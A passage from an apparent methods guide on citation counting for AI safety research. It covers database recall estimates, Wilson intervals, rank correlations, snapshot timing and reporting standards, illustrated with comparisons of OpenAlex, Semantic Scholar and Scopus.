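Citations to a joint paper can be counted in full for each organisation or divided among them. Epoch gave every company the full count, so a Microsoft and Nvidia paper with 32 citations added 32 to each company's total. This made little difference in its data because only 3.6% of papers involved more than one of the selected companies. It could matter much more for an organisation whose fellows nearly all also have a university affiliation. Publishing both full and divided totals would show how much the organisation's position depends on shared work.

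Organisations can also correct the databases. ROR's *OpenAlex webinar* (2026) recommended that institutions keep their ROR records up to date and check OpenAlex's matches. OpenAlex's editing tool for affiliations applies corrections in about a day, but OpenAlex launched it only for paying member institutions. Requests to fix author profiles have been much slower. Borrego and Urbano reported that one from August 2025 was still open three months later. Anyone with a deadline may do better to correct their own copy of the data first.

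## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of database

A ranking can still be wrong after a researcher merges versions, fixes venues and corrects affiliations, because the database may include most of the citations to one work and only half of those to another. Its counts don't show how many citations are missing, so the researcher needs to check them against a set of citations collected some other way.

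### Measuring a database's recall

A researcher can estimate a database's recall for a work, here the share of real citations to it that the database counts, in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of arXiv papers that are likely to cite the work, such as later papers on the same topic. Don't use the database's own list of citing papers, because that would give a recall of 100%.
2. Download the papers' source files and extract the bibliographies.
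3. Search the bibliographies for every title, arXiv number and web address the work has had.
4. Check the matches by hand, and keep the papers that really cite the work.
5. Look for those papers in the database's list of citing works, and accept any version of each.
6. Divide the number found by the number of papers kept.

If one sampled paper in ten cites the work, collecting 200 citations means searching 2,000 bibliographies, which a program can do.

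The second step can ruin the estimate. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrected an audit of 50 survey papers on language models that had failed at this step. The first version, from January 2026, extracted references from PDFs and reported that 17% of them led to no existing document. For the November version, İlter used the same papers' LaTeX source files and withdrew that result. The PDFs had yielded 5,514 citation strings from only 34 of the papers, while the source files yielded 9,281 references from all 50. Of the 939 references first reported as phantoms, at least 652 were real works. İlter found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%.

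Source files are especially useful for testing Semantic Scholar, which extracts bibliographies from PDFs. A test that also read the PDFs might fail on the same pages and so overestimate Semantic Scholar's recall.

Several of İlter's methods would work for a recall test:

- **Use the best file available.** İlter read `.bbl` files for 38 of the 50 papers, and used the main file or the cited entries of `.bib` files for the rest.
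- **Compare old and new titles.** arXiv's lookup service returns only a paper's latest title, so İlter also compared references with the title of the first version.
- **Require the important words to match.** Titles had to be at least 85% similar, and each substantive word of five or more letters needed a close counterpart. This keeps two titles that differ in one key term apart.
- **Separate "not found" from "not checked".** If a query to the database fails, the citation is unchecked, and counting it as missing would lower the recall.

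Suppose an invented safety paper has 200 confirmed citations in the sample, and the database lists 130 of them. Its estimated recall is 65%. A different sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a margin of error. İlter uses the Wilson score interval, which for a proportion p in a sample of n is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.65 and n = 200, the interval is (0.6596 ± 0.0668) / 1.0192, or about 58% to 71%. Finding 26 of 40 citations would also give 65%, but the interval would run from 50% to 78%.

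If the database lists 1,300 citations to the paper and its recall is 65%, the real number is probably about 2,000, with a range of roughly 1,820 to 2,240. This estimate assumes that all 1,300 are correct, which the researcher can test by opening a random sample. It also assumes that the database has the same recall for other documents as for arXiv papers with source files. That is harder to test, and recall for other documents could be higher or lower.

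The 70 missing citations are worth tracing because their causes can affect the ranking differently. When a database lacks a paper or its reference list, every work that paper cites loses a citation, whereas a failed match affects only one work. A work that is hard to match can therefore fall below others that the same people cite.

Missing reference lists are common even in collections that combine databases. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 263,393 records in four areas of AI research from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and found that the two databases' citation links overlapped only in part. After they merged the two and filled gaps from other sources, 66% of the records had a reference list. Some of the others may cite nothing, but many must be papers whose citations are missing from the data.

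Measuring recall separately for each of 50 works would take a long time. A reasonable compromise is to estimate it for groups, such as conference papers, arXiv-only preprints, and web articles, and then estimate it individually for the works whose rank matters most.

### When missing citations change the order

If a database finds 70% of the citations to every work, all the counts are too low but the ranking is correct. The ranking can change when recall, the share of citations the database finds, differs between works. Work A stays ahead of work B only if A's true citation count divided by B's is larger than B's recall divided by A's.

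The table shows this for two invented safety research agendas. Agenda A consists mainly of web articles and agenda B mainly of conference papers.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citations | 2,000 | 1,800 | A |
| Database 1 finds 70% of both | 1,400 | 1,260 | A |
| Database 2 finds 65% of A's and 80% of B's | 1,300 | 1,440 | B |
| Database 3 finds 90% of A's and 92% of B's | 1,800 | 1,656 | A |

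Agenda A has 1.11 times as many real citations as agenda B. In Database 2, B's recall is 1.23 times A's, which is enough to rank B above A. In Database 3, B's recall is only 1.02 times A's, so A still ranks higher.

When two neighbours in a ranking differ in form and nobody has measured recall, a 10% lead in citations means little. A fivefold lead would survive almost any plausible difference in recall, unless the database has no record of one of the works.

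The five example works would make a good test because they differ so much in form. Someone could look them up in Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex on the same day and see whether their ranking changes.

### Epoch's comparison of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar

Recall seems to differ between organisations. For *Who is leading in AI?*, Epoch AI matched 42,255 of its 66,175 company papers to Semantic Scholar by DOI on 31 October 2023. Semantic Scholar's citation counts were 1.9 times OpenAlex's on average, with a median ratio of 1.4. The average ratio by company ranged from 1.4 for Xerox to 4.2 for OpenAI, with DeepMind at 3.6. Two companies with equal counts in OpenAlex could therefore differ threefold in Semantic Scholar.

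Epoch also gives the mean number of citations per paper for some companies, based on OpenAlex. Multiplying those means by the ratios gives a rough idea of how the companies would compare in Semantic Scholar:

| Company | Mean citations in OpenAlex | Ratio | Rough Semantic Scholar equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 125 | 4.2 | 525 |
| DeepMind | 91 | 3.6 | 328 |
| Meta | 56 | 1.9 | 106 |
| Google | 43 | 2.1 | 90 |
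| Microsoft | 23 | 2.0 | 46 |
| Baidu | 19 | 2.0 | 38 |

The companies stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. OpenAI's mean goes from 5.4 to about 11.4 times Microsoft's. Meta's lead over Google shrinks from 30% to 18% and would disappear if Google's ratio were about 2.5.

The last column is only an illustration. The ratios appear to be averages over individual papers, and multiplying an average count by an average ratio can give the wrong mean. For example, a company might have two papers, one with 10 citations in OpenAlex and 50 in Semantic Scholar, the other with 1,000 and 1,200. The ratios are 5 and 1.2, which average 3.1. Multiplying the OpenAlex mean of 505 by 3.1 gives 1,566, but the real Semantic Scholar mean is 625. OpenAI's figure of 525 could be much too high for the same reason.

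The two sets of figures also describe different things. The means include only citations from a paper's publication year and the next three years. The ratios cover only papers matched by DOI, and they leave out papers with no citations in OpenAlex, which would include the worst failures.

The ratios also do not show which database is right. Epoch points out that OpenAlex may miss citations or Semantic Scholar may overcount them, for instance by counting the same citation from several sources. A recall test on a few OpenAI papers would help settle this.

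Part of the gap may come from split records. When two works in its OpenAlex data had the same title, Epoch kept only the one with more citations. Such duplicates made up 14% of its initial list. Semantic Scholar combines the citations of versions it has merged, so a paper with separate preprint and conference records in OpenAlex would show a large ratio even if OpenAlex had found every citation. This would affect a company more if many of its well-known papers had split records.

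Epoch kept the OpenAlex counts, partly because adjusting them wouldn't have changed its overall conclusions. The adjustment would have favoured OpenAI and DeepMind even more, and it would have favoured the Chinese companies no less than Meta, Google and Microsoft. Keeping the counts was reasonable for a comparison of large companies with wide gaps between them. But the ratios are from 2023, and OpenAlex has since rebuilt its database, so anyone comparing safety organisations today should calculate new ones. Dividing each organisation's total citations in one database by its total for the same papers in the other would be better, because papers with tiny counts then have little influence.

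More recent data suggest that citation counts for individual papers still differ between databases. Wilinski's *The Science Data Lake* (2026) matched records from several databases, including Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, by DOI across all fields. The correlation between two databases' citation counts ranged from 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that one database's counts follow the other's exactly, up to a constant factor and offset.

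### Rank correlation and the overlap of top lists

The correlation that Wilinski reports is Pearson's, which compares the counts themselves. It can be very misleading about order when a few papers have far more citations than the rest, as in this invented example:

| Paper | Citations in Database 1 | Rank | Citations in Database 2 | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 0 |
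| B | 40 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 20 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 9 |

Paper A has by far the most citations in both databases, but the other four papers rank in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation is still above 0.999 because it depends almost entirely on paper A.

Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by comparing ranks. For n works without ties, where d is the difference between a work's two ranks, it is:

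1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. In the example, the squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120, or 0.

Spearman's correlation has its own weakness, because it gives a change at the bottom of the list as much weight as the same change at the top. Suppose two databases rank the same 100 works. The top ten works in one database are in places 11 to 20 in the other, in the same order, and the next ten are in places 1 to 10. The remaining 80 have the same rank in both. Twenty works have each moved ten places, so the Spearman correlation is 0.988, even though the two top tens have no work in common.

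Readers usually care most about the top of a ranking, so a comparison should also give the share of top works that appear in both lists. Calculating this share for several list lengths, such as the top 10, 20 and 50, helps because a single cutoff can fall among works with nearly equal counts.

Rank correlation can use only works that have a citation count in both databases, so it leaves out the most serious disagreements, where one database lacks the work entirely. Comparing the overlap of top lists is more informative because a missing work counts as absent from the list. The researcher should leave the missing counts blank instead of entering zero, report how many works are missing, and name any that would have been near the top.

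Once recall has been measured, a program can also test the ranking by repeating it a thousand times, each time dividing every work's citation count by a recall drawn at random from its interval. The program then records each work's highest and lowest rank. If a work's rank varies from 4th to 15th, printing "7th" gives readers a false impression of precision. Where one recall estimate covers a group of works, the program should draw one value for the whole group, because an error in the estimate would affect all of them together.

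### Are rankings stable in practice?

Li and colleagues compared five branches of AI using OpenAlex data on 106,622 conference papers. They acknowledge that OpenAlex undercounts some papers but argue, without giving a test, that this doesn't significantly affect relative rankings when all the data come from one source under one counting rule.

The argument is plausible for their main comparisons. They measure a conference's influence partly by its h-index, which depends on how many papers pass a threshold of a few hundred citations, so a paper with 6,000 recorded citations raises it as much as one with 21,000. Errors in individual papers' citation counts also tend to average out over tens of thousands of papers.

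This may not hold for individual papers in their own data. They give 21,210 OpenAlex citations for "Attention Is All You Need" in one place and 6,466 in another, and the lower figure would move it from first to third among the machine learning papers they list. Using one source applies the same rules to every paper, but those rules can still work better for some papers than for others.

The best evidence that rankings survive a change of database comes from computer systems research. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) covers 2,088 papers from 50 conferences held in 2017, with citations counted exactly five years after each paper's publication. Google Scholar usually gave higher counts than Scopus, but the two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.99 for the 1,965 papers in both databases. Frachtenberg concludes that the choice of database makes little difference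 to relative comparisons.

That correlation is Pearson's, and the citation counts are uneven. The median paper had 23 citations, while seven had more than 1,000 and one of those had 5,229. Those few papers could account for much of the 0.99, so the figure doesn't show how similarly the two databases rank papers with 20 or 30 citations. It also leaves out the 123 papers that Scopus lacked, about 6% of the total.

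Still, rankings are probably quite stable in Frachtenberg's sample, because all the papers are from peer-reviewed conferences in one field and one year, so a database is likely to miss similar shares of their citations. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a list of AI safety research, which also contains preprints, workshop papers and web articles from many years. Scopus would have no standard count for four of the five example works.

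Lovakov and Sterligov found that German institutions ranked in nearly the same order by number of papers in OpenAlex and Scopus, with Spearman correlations of 0.984 for 2020 and 0.990 for 2021. But in 2020 the two databases' totals differed by more than 10% for two in five institutions. The order probably held because the institutions vary so much in size. Citation counts could agree less well than paper counts.

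Borrego and Urbano summarise a 2025 study in which Thelwall and Jiang concluded that OpenAlex is suitable for citation analysis in most fields. This supports using OpenAlex as a starting point, but a conclusion about whole fields can't guarantee the order of two particular works.

These studies suggest that a ranking is likely to survive a change of database if its items are of the same kind and age and the gaps between them are large. Epoch's six companies kept their order despite very uneven ratios because most of the gaps were wide. A list that mixes nonprofit reports with conference papers meets neither condition below the first few places, so its compiler has to test whether its order holds in another database.

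### Snapshot dates and indexing delay

Citation counts taken on different days can differ even if the databases are equally good. In Frachtenberg's sample, the median paper gained about 0.43 citations a month, or about five a year. That is enough to reorder papers with 20 or 30 citations if someone checks one database in January and the other in December. Highly cited work gains citations much faster.

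Counts can also fall. Two of Frachtenberg's papers briefly had citations in Google Scholar and then returned to zero. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, warns that Google Scholar's counts vary between queries as well as over time. Retrieving all the counts within a day or two and repeating a sample of the queries shows how large this variation is.

Databases also take time to add new papers, which proportionally reduces the citation counts of recent work most. If a database lacks all citing papers from the past six months, a work that gains citations at a steady rate loses 5% of its total if it is ten years old and half if it is one year old.

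This matters for AI safety because much of its literature is recent. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues found fewer papers from 2025 than from 2024 in each of their four areas, which they attribute to incomplete databases. The largest drop was in research on automating science with AI, from 5,362 papers to 3,843. Overall, their collection contained 89% of the relevant work cited in published surveys, but only 79% in automating science, where the surveys cited the most work from 2026.

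Conference papers show the same pattern. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) matched ICLR conference submissions with records in Semantic Scholar. It found more than 96% of each year's submissions from 2017 to 2020, but smaller shares from 2021 to 2025. The missing papers were mainly recent ones and rejected ones that had never been on arXiv.

New work would be at a disadvantage even in a perfect database. Of the 2,088 papers Frachtenberg studied, more than half (1,191) had no citations after six months, but only 32 had none after five years. A low count for a paper from this summer is therefore almost no evidence about its influence.

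One remedy is to count citations over the same period for every work, such as its first two years. Works less than two years old then belong in a separate list. Epoch counted citations from the publication year and the next three years, but it included papers too recent to have had the full period, which lowered those papers' counts.

The length of the period over which citations are counted also affects the ranking. When Epoch shortened it to the publication year and the next one, the top five companies by total citations stayed the same, but Intel fell from sixth to eighth and Alibaba rose from eleventh to ninth. With no limit, the top six stayed the same, but Tencent fell from seventh to ninth. The middle of the ranking was less stable than the top, as one would expect where the gaps between companies are smaller.

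Even with equal periods, the database may still lack the newest citing papers because of delay. The simplest solution is to stop counting some months before the snapshot, as Miura and Sakata did. A researcher can test whether the gap is long enough by repeating the count three months later with the same end date. If a work's count rises, either the database was still adding citing papers or it has since added references that were missing.

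### What a published count should report

Three recent studies report details that readers need to interpret citation counts. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* bases its totals on a single snapshot from May 2026 and reports that it dropped 20 papers it couldn't retrieve. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* gives its match rate for each year, which shows that coverage is least complete for the newest papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) compares 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences and states that 99.3% matched records in Semantic Scholar and that OpenAlex supplied the rest.

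Roughly 420 papers had missing citation counts that were filled in from OpenAlex. If OpenAlex gives lower counts than the first database, these papers are at a disadvantage. This hardly affects averages for whole conferences, but a ranking of individual works should label each count taken from OpenAlex.

A published count of safety research should give at least the following. The examples are invented.

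| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Database and the part of it used | OpenAlex, core only |
| Date and method of retrieval | Snapshot of 1 December 2026 |
| How the list was compiled | Written definition, search terms, five organisations' websites |
| Period for citing papers | First 24 months after each work appeared, ending 30 June 2026 |
| Treatment of versions | Versions merged for both cited and citing works |
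| Works without a record | 14 of 120, listed by title and left unranked |
| Recall | 80% for conference papers (160 of 200; interval 74% to 85%), 65% for web articles (130 of 200; interval 58% to 71%) |
| False citations | 3 of 100 checked by hand |
| Corrections | 9 venues and 22 affiliations, with the original entries kept |
| Comparison with another database | Semantic Scholar, same day: Spearman 0.91 for the 98 works in both; 7 of the top 10 in common |

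If the database's licence allows it, the researcher should also publish the identifiers of the citing records so that others can check and correct the counts.

The ranking can show some of this uncertainty. Works whose order depends on the database can share a range, such as "4th to 7th", and be listed alphabetically within it. Printing the ranks from both databases in adjacent columns would also let readers see which positions are the same in both.
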